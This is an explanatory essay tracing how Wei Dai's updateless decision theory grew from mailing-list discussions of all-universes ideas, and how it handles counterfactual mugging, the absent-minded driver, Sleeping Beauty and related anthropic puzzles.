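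UDT1 also improves on the five-step procedure of March 2006 in how it handles the tails run. If the predictor proves a theorem about S without running it, the earlier procedure leaves out the tails run, and the agent keeps its $100.

*another attempt to explain udt* gives a plainer version of the argument, with cookies in place of money. By assumption, your decision affects both the heads and tails universes, and the two have equal weight, so agreeing to pay wins more cookies overall. It also describes how UDT treats copies with the phrase "You're all your copies at once", which is almost what Dai had proposed in June 2002 and then withdrew.

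The wiki article applies the same reasoning to threats. A woman threatens to hunt down and beat up anyone who steals from her. If somebody steals a small amount anyway, under causal decision theory she should let it go, since carrying out the threat can only cost her more. Suppose a theft costs her $10 and revenge another $50. If people always steal from someone who lets thefts go but only 1 per cent of the time from someone who takes revenge, letting thefts go costs her $10 and taking revenge costs 0.01 × $60 = $0.60 on average. A UDT agent therefore takes revenge in the rare case where the threat fails, though, as with Omega, an agent who considers only what can still happen will find this pointless.

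All these results depend on the mathematical intuition subroutine. Like the consequence functions of Dai's 2002 framework, it has to supply what would follow from an act that the agent will not perform. Dai assumed that it would find the right connection between S and the predictor, so his post specifies how to use such judgements but not how to form them. According to the wiki article, nobody has yet properly formalised uncertainty about logical facts. The article also quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares, who recalled that Dai did not want to use causal diagrams and was waiting for a method in which the agent conditions on its own output, as an evidentialist would, but with probabilities for logical facts.

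### All of mathematics as the default

Dai's last example in the August post goes back to the mailing list's founding idea. It concerns an AI in a "Level IV multiverse", Tegmark's name for his ensemble of all mathematical structures. Such an AI needs preferences over all of these structures. Dai suggested a utility function over combinations of sentences in a formal set theory, where each combination describes a way mathematics might be.

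The AI would then "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. In this theory, an agent's output is a mathematical fact, since it is what S returns for X. Until the AI decides, it does not know that fact or the others that follow from it. Choosing an output settles them without changing any mathematical truth. Most theorems, such as those about prime numbers, do not depend on what S returns, so they contribute equally to every option.

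Dai proposed Level IV as the default setting for a general decision theory because nobody can rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically, and because people may have preferences about mathematical structures directly, in which case their physical existence does not matter. He had made a similar argument in March 2006. He acknowledged that this setting requires solutions to both of his open problems in their most general forms, covering uncertainty about any area of mathematics and human preferences about any mathematical object.

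### Two designers and one game

In the comments, Dai soon raised a problem he had not solved. Omega asks two people each to design an AI. Each AI will face Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging on its own, and then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against the other AI without seeing its source code. Each designer receives their AI's total score.

Dai thought the designers' decisions would be logically independent, so each would do better if their own AI defected. But if both used TDT, each AI would recognise that the other reasons the same way, and both would cooperate. A designer would then have to add an exception for the prisoner's dilemma, and Dai wanted a theory without exceptions.

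Dai suggested that an AI might do whatever its creator would want. For each input, it would work out what output its creator would have written in a giant table, given unlimited time to prepare it. If the creator followed causal decision theory, Dai conjectured, the AI would take one box in Newcomb's problem but defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Another commenter pointed out that if Omega had made its prediction before the creator began programming, a causal creator would see no benefit in an AI that pays, so the table entry would be "refuse". Dai agreed. His AI would therefore take account of predictions made after its creation but ignore earlier ones, which is the timing problem of causal decision theory moved from the moment of decision to the moment of the AI's creation.

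Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied to dispute the claim that the designers' choices were independent. Dai had used one argument to conclude that both designers would defect. If the same argument leads both to the same choice, their choices are physically independent but "extremely dependent" logically. According to the reply, a TDT agent cooperates if choosing to do so makes it sufficiently more likely that the other agent cooperates too, and defects against an opponent whose choice has nothing to do with its own.

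Dai answered with the example of a designer whose brain lesion makes him defect but does not affect his programming skill. If everybody else cooperates, he takes their money. Someone replied that this man is merely lucky, and that others cannot get the same result by deliberately imitating him, because if they decided to defect, similar people would too.

Dai's exchange with Finney in July 2002 had also left open whether prisoners who are different people should cooperate. The August formula allows either answer, because the two AIs cooperate if the mathematical intuition subroutine finds a strong enough connection between them and defect if it finds none. UDT1 does not independently explain how strong the connection between two human designers is.

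### What came from the list

The August post presents itself as a synthesis of ideas discussed on LessWrong with "a few of my own". The wiki article goes further and describes UDT as "something like a guess about TDT", which Dai made because Yudkowsky was slow to publish. Dai's opening remarks support this as an account of why he wrote the post when he did. As an account of where its contents came from, it is incomplete, because Dai had already published versions of several of them:

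| Element of the August post | On the mailing lists | On LessWrong and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One output wherever the program runs | Dai's oracle, February 2001; Finney's identical programs, July 2002 | Yudkowsky's TDT |
| An agent that knows its own source code | Dai's thread "prove your source code" on SL4, July 2008 | Discussion of programs that can read each other's code |
| Utility over all the programs together | Dai's messages of 2001 and 2007 | The "global decision" of June 2009 |
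| A choice made in ignorance of logic | Dai's framework, August 2002 | Lipman's work on agents without logical omniscience |
| No updating on observations | Dai's altruist and the digit of pi, February 2003 | Nesov's counterfactual mugging, March 2009 |
| All mathematical structures as the default | The list's founding idea, January 1998; Dai's procedure, March 2006 | Tegmark's multiverse |

A resemblance between two texts by the same person is some evidence that one grew out of the other, but people also forget their own ideas and reinvent them. Dai had forgotten Finney's July 2002 message until he came across it again. Dai's later remarks are better evidence than resemblance for most of the connections.

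In August 2010, Dai told another LessWrong member that Tegmark's multiverse had been one of his main inspirations for UDT, and pointed to his March 2006 message as an early version. This directly supports the last row of the table. It also indicates that the Level IV example was not an afterthought, even though it comes at the end of the post. Many years later, in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, Dai mentioned "my pre-LW proto-UDT ideas" as an example of his unusual intuitions, but did not say which ideas he meant.

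A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Shock Level 5* describes the route in more detail. Judging by its content, the comment must be Dai's. He had spent much of the late 1990s looking for a coherent way to think about probability when people have many copies. He began with the idea that your experience is equally likely to continue down any branch. When he could not make this idea work, he "went down the road of UDASSA and then UDT". He wished there were a simple argument against it, so that others would not spend too long on it.

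Somebody in the same thread suggested comparing two ways to end up with ten copies of you: making all ten at once, or making two and then replacing one of them with nine. Suppose your experience is equally likely to continue in each new copy. In the first procedure, each person has a one-in-ten chance of being you. In the second, the copy left alone has a one-in-two chance, and each of the nine has a one-in-eighteen chance. The probabilities depend on the order of copying, even though the ten people at the end may be exactly the same. UDT1 avoids this problem because an agent using it works out only what follows if all ten return a given output.

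The comment agrees with the introduction to *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, where Dai says that he came up with UDASSA and moved away from it before UDT. Together they establish the order of his views and show that he changed them because attempts to say how likely one is to be a particular observer had failed. Those attempts had been the list's central project.

Other evidence suggests that Dai was thinking about these questions shortly before he wrote the theory. In late May 2009, he asked how an AI should deal with uncertainty without a universal distribution, citing both his 2005 thread from the everything list and a LessWrong discussion of open problems. The post on vaccine buttons followed less than two weeks later.

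LessWrong's clearest contribution was Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem. Dai's February 2003 argument against updating had applied only to altruists, but Nesov's problem shows that an agent can lose by updating even if it cares only about its own money. It was also the first example in the August post. It is less clear how much LessWrong contributed to the idea of treating the agent as a program. Finney had described the copies discussed in July 2002 as deterministic programs, and Dai had been writing about source code on SL4 in 2008. But Yudkowsky's unpublished theory also treated a choice as the output of a computation, and Dai wrote his post partly to fill the gap it left.

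The two communities are hard to separate completely because they shared members and readers. Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, wrote to the old list on 14 March about a visit to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the research organisation that Yudkowsky had founded. He had attended a small workshop on decision theory there and found the all-universes idea "very well-received". He also learnt that many of the institute's people had been following the list for years. Some of the "ideas discussed in this forum" that he credited in August 2009 may therefore have originally reached LessWrong from the list.

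In his message, Dai linked to nine LessWrong posts, beginning with *Towards a New Decision Theory*, as a summary of his current thoughts on decision theory, probability, anthropic reasoning and the ultimate ensemble. He explained that he had first wanted to reach a different audience but had come to prefer LessWrong's voting, threaded comments and standards of clarity. He planned to keep spending most of his time there and invited the list's members to join him.

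## The old puzzles about observers, reworked without updating

Three weeks after publishing UDT, Dai applied it to Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, a case his 2002 framework had left open. He began the post, *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* (3 September 2009), by saying that puzzles in anthropic reasoning had first prompted him to consider UDT. This statement is better evidence of UDT's origins than his recollections from years later, because he wrote it so soon after publishing the theory.

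In the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, a philosopher who accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA) tells physicists not to test theory T1 against the equally plausible T2, because T2 implies a trillion times as many observers. Dai turned this into a decision problem by adding stakes. The test costs one dollar. If the physicists skip it and assume T2, but T1 is true, they will build a power plant that blows up and kills someone.

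A UDT agent assigns a total weight of 0.5 to the programs in which T1 is true and 0.5 to those in which T2 is true, and it does not change these weights on finding that it exists. But its algorithm runs about a trillion times as often in the T2 programs, so for every death that skipping the test causes under T1, skipping it saves a trillion people a dollar each under T2.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the utility function. Suppose a life is worth $10 million. Someone who adds up everyone's gains and losses compares $1 trillion with $10 million and skips the test, as the philosopher advises. Someone who cares about the average in each world compares $1 with $10 million and pays for the test. Someone who thinks no number of one-dollar savings can make up for a death also pays for it.

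Dai noted the parallel with a problem of Yudkowsky's, which asks whether one person should suffer torture to spare a vast number of people a speck of dust in the eye. He concluded that UDT converts anthropic problems into ethical ones, and was unsure what to do about it. A person with firm views on probability could adjust their morality to fit, or vice versa, and Dai had gone back and forth between these options. He also allowed that the link between anthropics and ethics might mean the whole approach was wrong.

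One commenter complained that UDT only passes the problem on to an unspecified "preference". Dai replied that the link to preference is informative, because anyone with strong arguments for or against SIA learns something about their own preferences. Another commenter gave the example of someone who accepts SIA and maximises expected utility. That person has to skip the test, although an outsider would see this as a 50 per cent risk of killing somebody to save a dollar.

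Others questioned whether the philosopher was wrong. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, observed that the known universe has kept getting bigger, so a philosopher who always predicted a bigger universe would have done well. A reader answered that the steady-state theory implied a larger universe than the Big Bang theory but still lost to it.

Another comment described an infinite list of theories, in which the nth has probability 2⁻ⁿ and each has a trillion times as many observers as the one before. Under SIA, each theory's weight is 2⁻ⁿ × 10¹²ⁿ, and these weights grow without limit, so no probabilities can be proportional to them. UDT does not need such probabilities, but its expected utility calculation produces the same infinite sum if the agent values total rather than average welfare.

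Commenters also discussed whether a UDT agent should update on its own calculations. Suppose counterfactual mugging uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is 0, Omega asks you for $100. If it is 1, Omega pays you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid if the digit were 0. One commenter, apparently Dai, judging from context, thought you should keep your money if you calculate that the digit is 0. He argued that if it were 1, Omega's simulation of you would compute a 1 and pay. The reply was that Omega predicts what you would do if the digit were 0, so anyone who refuses in that case gets nothing when it is 1. The reply is correct on Omega's rules as stated, so the case for not updating can extend to an agent's own calculations.

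### A driver who cannot tell two junctions apart

On 16 September, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai discussed a problem that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had introduced in 1997. A driver comes to junction X and, if he continues, to junction Y. Leaving the road at X is worth 0, leaving at Y is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1. The junctions look the same, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. If he continues with probability p at each, the expected payoff of a trip is

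4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, and always leaving is worth 0.

When he reaches a junction, he may reason that he is at X with probability α and at Y with probability 1 − α. From Y, his expected payoff is 4 − 3p, so he now tries to maximise

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

A driver who planned on p = 2/3 reaches X on every trip and Y on two thirds of them, so he puts α at 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. With α fixed, the formula gives its highest value at p = 1/3. If he acts on this at both junctions, his average payoff is only 1. He has abandoned the best plan, although he always knew he would reach a junction and learnt nothing else there.

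A commenter called pengvado let α vary with p, as 1/(1 + p). The formula then becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is greatest at about p = 0.53. This still isn't the best plan, and pengvado explained that the formula counts the payoff from a trip past both junctions twice, although the driver receives it only once. Another commenter suggested counting the payoff at one junction. It is 4p − 3p² if counted at X and p(4 − 3p) if counted at Y, which the driver reaches with probability p. These are equal, so the best p is again 2/3.

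In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the article from which Dai took his title, Aumann, Hart and Perry had denied any inconsistency between planning and acting. Their driver takes his behaviour at the other junction as given and asks whether he would gain by changing what he does at this one. If he expects to continue two thirds of the time, then continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to change his plan. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* likewise concludes that the danger of abandoning it is only apparent.

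This resembles the equilibrium Dai had looked for between copies in July 2002, but by 2009 he preferred to choose the plan directly. He pointed out that several choices can pass the test Aumann and colleagues propose, although only one is the best plan. If the driver cannot randomise, the best plan is always to continue, but no choice passes the test. When he expects always to continue, he is equally likely to be at either junction, and leaving is worth 2 on average, compared with 1 for continuing. When he expects always to leave, he must be at X, and continuing would win him 4.

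In Dai's UDT solution, a program represents the trip. It calls the agent's algorithm at X and, if the answer is "continue", again at Y, each time supplying a random string. Without estimating α, the algorithm gets the highest average payoff by returning "exit" for a third of the possible strings.

This gave the right decision, but Dai said that "epistemically it doesn't seem very satisfying" because it makes no use of the probability of being at X. One commenter replied that this probability depends on how the driver chooses, so he must choose before he can calculate it. A later commenter said there is no such probability, because on some trips the driver is at both X and Y. The first reply is enough to explain the decision, and it lets the driver keep α = 0.6 as the probability that he is at X, given his choice.

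### Bets on Sleeping Beauty

The disagreement over α closely resembles one about Sleeping Beauty, a problem the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she does not know which day it is, and people disagree about how likely she should think it is that the coin landed heads.

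"Halfers" answer 1/2, because she always knew she would wake and so has learnt nothing about the coin. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because only one of the three awakenings she might be experiencing follows heads. If the reference class is her own awakenings, SSA gives the halfer answer and SIA gives the thirder answer.

A UDT agent considers what she stands to win. Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can pay x dollars for a ticket that returns $1 if the coin landed tails, and that she wants as much money as possible in total. If every ticket counts, a policy of buying is worth

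0.5 × 2(1 − x) + 0.5 × (−x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should buy at any price below 67 cents, like a thirder. If the experimenters honour and charge for only one ticket per experiment, it is worth

0.5 × (1 − x) + 0.5 × (−x) = 0.5 − x,

and she should buy below 50 cents, like a halfer. The weight of each coin result is 0.5 in both calculations. Only the number of payments after tails differs.

Another commenter objected that pengvado's formula for α implied the thirder answer. Pengvado replied similarly that his α was for bets offered and settled separately at each junction. The objector proposed the halfer's α = 1 − p/2 instead, but when he put it into the same expected-payoff formula, he still got the wrong plan, with p at about 0.58.

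Schwarz (2008) had argued in *The Absentminded Driver* that the paradox disappears for halfers. The two results are compatible, because the formula also assumes that a driver at X will continue with probability p, and a halfer assigns a different probability. With p = 2/3, a halfer gives a probability of 1/3 to a trip that ends at X. He divides the remaining 2/3, for trips that continue past X, equally between being at X now and being at Y now. Given that he is at X, the probability that he will continue is therefore 1/2. His overall expected payoff remains 4p − 3p², so he keeps to his plan, but he has to accept that learning he is at X would change the odds of a random choice he has yet to make.

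### Green rooms and red rooms

The same month, Yudkowsky presented a dilemma in which updating on one's own situation leads to a bad choice. Twenty copies of you wake in rooms whose colors depend on a binary digit of pi that you don't know. Eighteen wake in green rooms and two in red ones if the digit is 1, and the numbers are reversed if it is 0. An experimenter then asks everyone in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He does so only if they all say yes. You care equally about all the copies.

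You wake in a green room and update to a 90 per cent probability of heads. Saying yes now seems to be worth

0.9 × ($18 − $6) + 0.1 × ($2 − $54) = +$5.60.

Before the experiment, you would have valued a policy of saying yes in a green room at

0.5 × ($18 − $6) + 0.5 × ($2 − $54) = −$20.

A UDT agent uses the original weights and says no. An altruist who updates counts the evidence twice, as Dai had warned in February 2003.

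Yudkowsky first suspected that the problem came from adding up the gains of a varying number of friends, but he found that it also arises for an agent that cares only about paperclips. Suppose a unanimous yes creates one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails. To an agent that has updated to a 90% chance of heads, saying yes seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 paperclips, but before the coin is flipped, the policy of saying yes is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. He concluded that agents that update on anthropic evidence would want to modify themselves to stop doing so.

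He was unhappy with this conclusion because, without anthropic reasoning, he saw no way to reject the idea that we are "Boltzmann brains", minds that form for a moment in random fluctuations. Dai answered that an AI using UDT would never conclude that it was or was not such a brain, because it is always both. It would conclude only that most of the value it can create lies near its ordinary instances. That is enough for making decisions, but it changes the subject in the way Finney had objected to in 2001.

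Bostrom suggested in conversation that the copies should divide responsibility for the result. After heads, each of the 18 people in green rooms is responsible for creating 1/18 of a paperclip. After tails, each of the two is responsible for destroying 3/2 paperclips. Answering yes is then worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclips, so an agent can still assign heads a 90 per cent probability and refuse. Yudkowsky disliked the idea, though the same division of credit works in Dai's die example of 2007.

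A reader called Psy-Kosh restated the problem without the copying. Twenty people agree on a strategy, and then each draws a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red marbles or the reverse. The experimenter puts Yudkowsky's question to everyone who drew green. Anyone holding a green marble should surely be 90 per cent confident that most of the marbles are green, yet the group does best if they refuse. Yudkowsky called this "an extremely good point". Psy-Kosh's version shows that the conflict does not depend on copies or on treating one's own existence as evidence.

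The key feature of the game is that many people make one joint decision about one set of payments. Another commenter proposed giving each person in a green room a separate game. There would then be 18 sets of payments after heads and 2 after tails, and a policy of saying yes would be worth 0.5 × 18 × $12 − 0.5 × 2 × $52 = +$56. On average, ten people are in green rooms, so this is $5.60 each, the same figure that the updated probability gave. As with Beauty's tickets, the 90 per cent is right for payments that each person receives separately.

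The dilemma is therefore a weaker argument against updating than Yudkowsky first thought. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a later post, argues that SIA can be justified as a rule of belief regardless of how well it combines with evidential decision theory (EDT). Psy-Kosh's marble problem supports this, since few people would give up the 90 per cent probability there. Another later post, *Outlawing Anthropics*, recommends restating the problem without words like "I" and "me", for instance by imagining a number tattooed on each agent. The utility function then has to specify whose gains count.

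### Two numbered copies

In February 2010, Dai's *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* corrected a flaw in UDT. In its example, Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its number and chooses A or B without consulting the other. Together they win $20 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Under UDT1, copy 1 considers what would happen if its program returned A for the input "1". The result depends on what the program returns for "2", which copy 1 has not yet worked out, so A and B look equally good. Copy 2 faces the same tie. If both copies break the tie by choosing the first letter, they win nothing.

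UDT1.1 avoids this by choosing a whole policy. There are four policies here, and the two that give different letters to the two numbers each win $20. If both copies carry out the same search and settle ties alphabetically, both find "A for 1, B for 2", and each then follows its own part. In general, the agent calculates the expected utility of each policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all lists E of execution histories. M(f, E) is the probability, according to the mathematical intuition, that the programs will run as E describes if the agent follows f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total, and for input X it returns f*(X). As McAllister points out, the search does not depend on the input, so an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat it. An observation only tells the agent which part of the policy applies.

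Dai explained that he had been describing UDT1's solutions as if it already chose a whole policy at once. The driver's plan to exit on a third of all random strings, for example, is a whole policy. Dai had assumed that choosing each action separately would somehow produce the best policy.

One commenter argued that UDT1 can win the $20 without correction if it is given a mathematical intuition in which copy 1 expects to win by choosing A and copy 2 by choosing B. When someone called this cheating, the commenter replied that it was an existence proof. It does prove that UDT1's formula allows the right answer, but whoever writes such an intuition has to choose the policy first, and UDT1.1 has the agent make that choice.

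The flaw affects only cases where the copies receive different inputs. If two copies with the same input win $100 when both press button 1 and $200 when both press button 2, UDT1 presses button 2, because one output determines both choices. The correction is harder to apply because the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of inputs. An agent that answers yes or no to each of 20 possible inputs has 2²⁰ policies, more than a million. The number is manageable for simple anthropic puzzles, and *SUDT* offers a toy version of the theory for solving them by hand.

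### Armstrong's agents

With Beauty's tickets, the terms of the bet changed while her values stayed the same. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, kept the bet fixed and changed the values. He describes his theory, known as ADT, as the anthropic version of UDT. It uses the ordinary probability of the coin toss and assigns no probability to being a particular observer. At each awakening, Beauty can buy a coupon for x pounds that pays £1 if the coin landed tails:

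| What she values | Value of a policy of buying | Buys below | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single cause, or the total welfare of her copies | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 1.5x | £2/3 | SIA |
| The average welfare of her copies | ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x | £1/2 | SSA |
| Only herself, defined physically | ½(1 − x) − ¼x = ½ − 0.75x | £2/3 | SIA |
| Only herself, defined psychologically | ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x | £1/2 | SSA |

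The selfish cases are easiest to follow in a version where nobody exists before the coin toss. Tails creates two identical people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and heads creates one of them, each equally likely. A physically selfish Beauty does not care what happens if only Snow White exists, so she multiplies a loss after heads by a probability of 1/4. A psychologically selfish Beauty regards whoever exists after heads as herself, so she multiplies that loss by 1/2.

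Armstrong derives these choices from three principles. The first is that, on Sunday, an agent who cares about a cause or about all her copies can commit her later selves to the policy she prefers then. For cases with no Sunday self, he adds a second, that how people came to face a choice does not matter. For selfish agents, he adds a third, that situations with the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs call for the same choice. The results for selfish agents are less secure than the others because, as Armstrong admits, a causal decision theorist could object that the third principle treats the two copies' choices as linked.

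The theory also recasts the problem of choosing a reference class. A Beauty who values average welfare will pay up to £0.50 if she cares about no one unaffected by the bet, up to £0.57 if she cares about one such person, and up to £0.66 if she cares about 98. SSA likewise moves towards SIA's answer as the reference class grows. The question of which observers you might have been becomes a question of whom you care about, which you can settle by looking at your own values. *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* extends this treatment to the doomsday argument and similar puzzles, and finds that they seem less strange when stated as claims about behaviour.

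Armstrong introduces "self-confirming linkings" for agents who are not identical. A linking restricts the joint decisions that two agents can reach, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads them to make it true. In a prisoner's dilemma, "we will both choose the same" is self-confirming, because two players who believe it will both cooperate. If they instead believe "we will choose opposite ways", both will defect, which makes the belief false. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. This covers the amnesiac prisoners that Dai and Finney disagreed about in 2002, but only if both prisoners would adopt it. Agents who can disagree about how to share the gains also need a way to bargain, which Armstrong leaves out.

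A LessWrong member later objected that at least some anthropic questions must have answers that do not depend on anyone's values, such as how many tails a person will remember after going through many of these experiments. Suppose tails always adds a second copy, and everyone repeats the experiment until they have seen 100 tosses. If all possible outcomes occur and every final copy counts equally, the copies remember an average of about 67 tails. If you instead follow one copy, chosen at random after each split, the average is 50. A UDT agent can work out how to bet in either case once it knows the stakes and its own values, but UDT does not determine how many tails a person should expect to remember.

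## Which all-universes assumptions the theory still needs

Dai ended his August 2009 post with an AI that has preferences over all of mathematics, which he proposed as the default. The formula itself needs only a list of one or more programs, a utility function over their histories and a mathematical intuition. *Towards a New Decision Theory* represents counterfactual mugging with one short program and the urn with another. One can therefore remove the mailing list's assumptions one at a time and check whether UDT still works.

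### Does every universe have to exist?

In counterfactual mugging under UDT, heads and tails each have a weight of 0.5, so paying is worth $5,050 and refusing is worth $100. If all universes exist, heads and tails both occur, and the weights are how much each one counts.

Now suppose there is only one universe and the coin landed once. The weights can then be credences, the degrees of belief a person would have had before the toss about how the coin would land. The calculation uses the same numbers, so UDT still recommends paying.

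UDT's recommendation depends on the agent keeping the weight of tails at 0.5 after seeing heads. An agent that lowers it to 0 will refuse. But whether to adjust the weights after an observation is a separate question from whether tails happened anywhere, so UDT permits the all-universes hypothesis without requiring it.

This rereading leaves an agent's choices unchanged only if its preferences do not depend on how many universes are real. In the discussion of *I like simplicity but not that much*, a LessWrong post from February 2014, one participant said he would care about a real ensemble differently from a single universe drawn at random with the same weights. He attributed the difference to risk aversion.

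Suppose one option saves one person however a coin lands, while another saves two people on heads and nobody on tails. If only one result will actually happen, a cautious person may prefer the certain rescue. If both results happen with equal weight, both options save the same total, so someone who cares only about that total has no risk to avoid. Dai's 2007 example of a person who wants different fruit in different universes also depends on both universes being real. UDT can represent either kind of preference, so the existence of other universes can change a decision by changing what the agent wants.

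### Paying when tails never happened

The calculation does not explain why somebody who has already seen heads should act on it. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, published in November 2023, discusses what could persuade a person who does not already follow the theory. According to the post, acting this way does mean "doing something that, to first approximation, is bad by one's current lights".

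A person might pay because, before the toss, it is worth committing to pay. Nobody knows in advance which problems of this kind they will meet, so it makes sense to adopt a general policy of acting as one would have wanted to commit to acting. This reason works even if there is only one universe, but it does not apply to someone "born into" the problem, with no chance to commit before the coin landed. It also fails for a causal decision theorist who commits only after Omega has made its prediction.

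Another reason to pay is concern for the person in the tails branch. If that branch is real, somebody in it is $10,000 richer if you pay, and you may care about her money as much as your own. This reason applies even to someone born into the problem, if they think the other branch is likely enough to exist. Someone who believes in only one universe can also have preferences about what would have happened, but has to explain why a gain that nobody receives is worth $100. Under the all-universes hypothesis, somebody does receive it. This still doesn't persuade an orthodox causal decision theorist, because their payment causes nothing in the other branch.

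A third reason is that you might be Omega's simulation, but *Disentangling four motivations* raises two complications. Omega may run only a rough simulation, which might answer differently from you. It could also simulate an agent that reasons as you do but has different goals. If you want paperclips and the simulated agent wants staplers, that agent has no reason of its own to earn you paperclips.

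*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a LessWrong post of March 2024, argues against paying when you haven't committed to it. Once the coin has landed heads, the tails world "simply doesn't exist", so the author sees no reason to decide as if it hadn't landed. He adds that he can't prove someone wrong if their basic principle is that a decision should be the best one under the original probabilities.

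If the other branch does not exist, someone who made no earlier commitment can justify paying only by accepting that principle or by caring about unreal outcomes. UDT assumes the principle, so its recommendation to pay is not an independent reason to accept the principle. If the branch does exist, ordinary concern for the person in it can be a reason to pay.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* attributes the disputed recommendations to a consideration like "cooperating with your past self" rather than to decision theory. A person can then admit that refusing to pay after heads would leave her richer, and still pay because she would have wanted that before the toss. This makes paying easier to accept if there is only one universe, but an agent created after the toss has no past self to cooperate with.

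Even if the ensemble of universes is real, it does not help much when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, because if the digit is 0, it is 0 in every universe. *Disentangling four motivations* expresses the opinion that caring about impossible worlds is "nonsensical". One possible way out is that in some universes Omega may have made the opposite bet on the same digit, and your choice would affect what happens there.

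Suppose Omega returns every week and uses the same digit each time. An agent that keeps its original weights for the digit will pay $100 a week, or $5,200 a year, even though it worked out long ago that the digit cannot be the one that would have earned it money. If Omega used a coin instead, the agent could at least reason that the other result had been possible.

A commenter on the post suggested treating this as a trade between agents who know different things. One agent knows that the digit is odd, a hypothetical second agent knows that it is even, and a third doesn't know which it is. The first agent can dismiss the second as impossible, but the third cannot. If the first cares about an agreement with the third, it has an indirect reason to consider the second. The theory then doesn't need the impossible world to exist, but it does need the first agent to care how things look to someone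 who knows less.

### Universes that are not programs

Schmidhuber's version of the all-universes hypothesis requires every universe to be the output of a program, but UDT does not. Dai wrote in August 2009 that he was referring to programs for simplicity and that the discussion also covers universes that no program can compute. The formula requires only that the agent can judge how a universe's history would depend on the agent's output.

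Members of the list had wanted programs because the universal distribution weights programs by their length. UDT doesn't need the lengths because the utility function sets the weights. An AI that follows UDT could give some weight to universes in which the aliens' black box really solves the halting problem. Dai objected in 2005 that UDASSA gives those universes no weight.

UDT drops the claim that universes are computable, but it still treats the agent as a program, and its account of prediction relies on this. There are also still practical limits on what an agent can represent. The agent's designer must write down its preferences in some language, and Dai had argued in 2005 that no such language can describe every possible world.

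### Four readings of a weight

Does UDT need an objective measure to supply its weights? Dai considered what the weights might mean in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a post of December 2009. He listed four readings that he had considered or held at various times, each with its problems:

| What is real | What the weight expresses | Dai's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Only one possible world | A belief about which world is real | It seems arbitrary which world is real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would be very lucky to be alive. We know nothing about how one world came to be selected. |
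| All possible worlds | A belief about which world I am in | Before any observation, there seems to be no reason to favour one world, but the weights cannot all be equal. |
| All to different degrees | How real each world is | The degrees seem arbitrary, and before any observation we know nothing about what determines them. |
| All possible worlds | How much I care about each world | The degrees of concern seem arbitrary, although people may be allowed arbitrary values. This also adds a hard problem to the existing ones about values. |

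Dai thought arbitrariness was the main difficulty with all four. The weights are supposed to represent total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. The universal distribution, for example, depends on which universal Turing machine is chosen, and Dai asked where that information came from.

He considered the reply that evolution gave people useful information before they made any observations. But he argued that if we can trust this information, it must be because evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating. Evolution would then need starting weights too, and the question of how to choose them would remain.

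He leaned towards the interpretation based on care, because arbitrariness is least of a problem for it. UDT's calculations are the same under all four interpretations, so the theory allows an objective measure but does not require one.

One reader asked why, if the weights are free, people should not care only about worlds where everything goes well for them. Judging from context, it was Dai who answered that a person presumably cares about other worlds too and wants to improve them. He asked whether someone with a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real would spend all their money on lottery tickets. If not, he suggested, they already care more about simple worlds.

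The reader conceded that this was a good point. But a later comment raised essentially the same objection Finney had made in 2001. Its writer remembered that he had tried wishful thinking when young and it had failed. He took this as evidence about what he would experience next, but that seems to be a different question from what he cares about.

### Caring without a degree of existence

The researcher Scott Garrabrant defended a version of the caring view in February 2014. He accepted an ensemble at least as large as Tegmark's but denied that any part of it is more real or more likely than another. He illustrated this with an imaginary conversation about creatures that evolve in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow fixed rules.

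In the conversation, speaker A says a computer simulation of the creatures has reached a crisis in their history. Speaker B hopes they will survive. A then says the project has been cancelled, but B still hopes they will survive, because the rules determine what happens to them whether or not anybody runs the simulation. When B learns that the rules actually take millions of bits to describe, B still cares about the creatures, but much less. B prefers interesting worlds that come from simple beginnings.

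A asks how B can expect to observe simple things without a measure of existence. B answers that he prepares for simple things because his actions matter more to him in the cases where he observes them, and asks how that differs from expecting them. For decisions, there may be no difference. When A asks why they find themselves in a simple world, B replies that calling this unlikely already assumes a measure. His reply is consistent, but it rejects the request to explain something that Finney had wanted a measure to explain.

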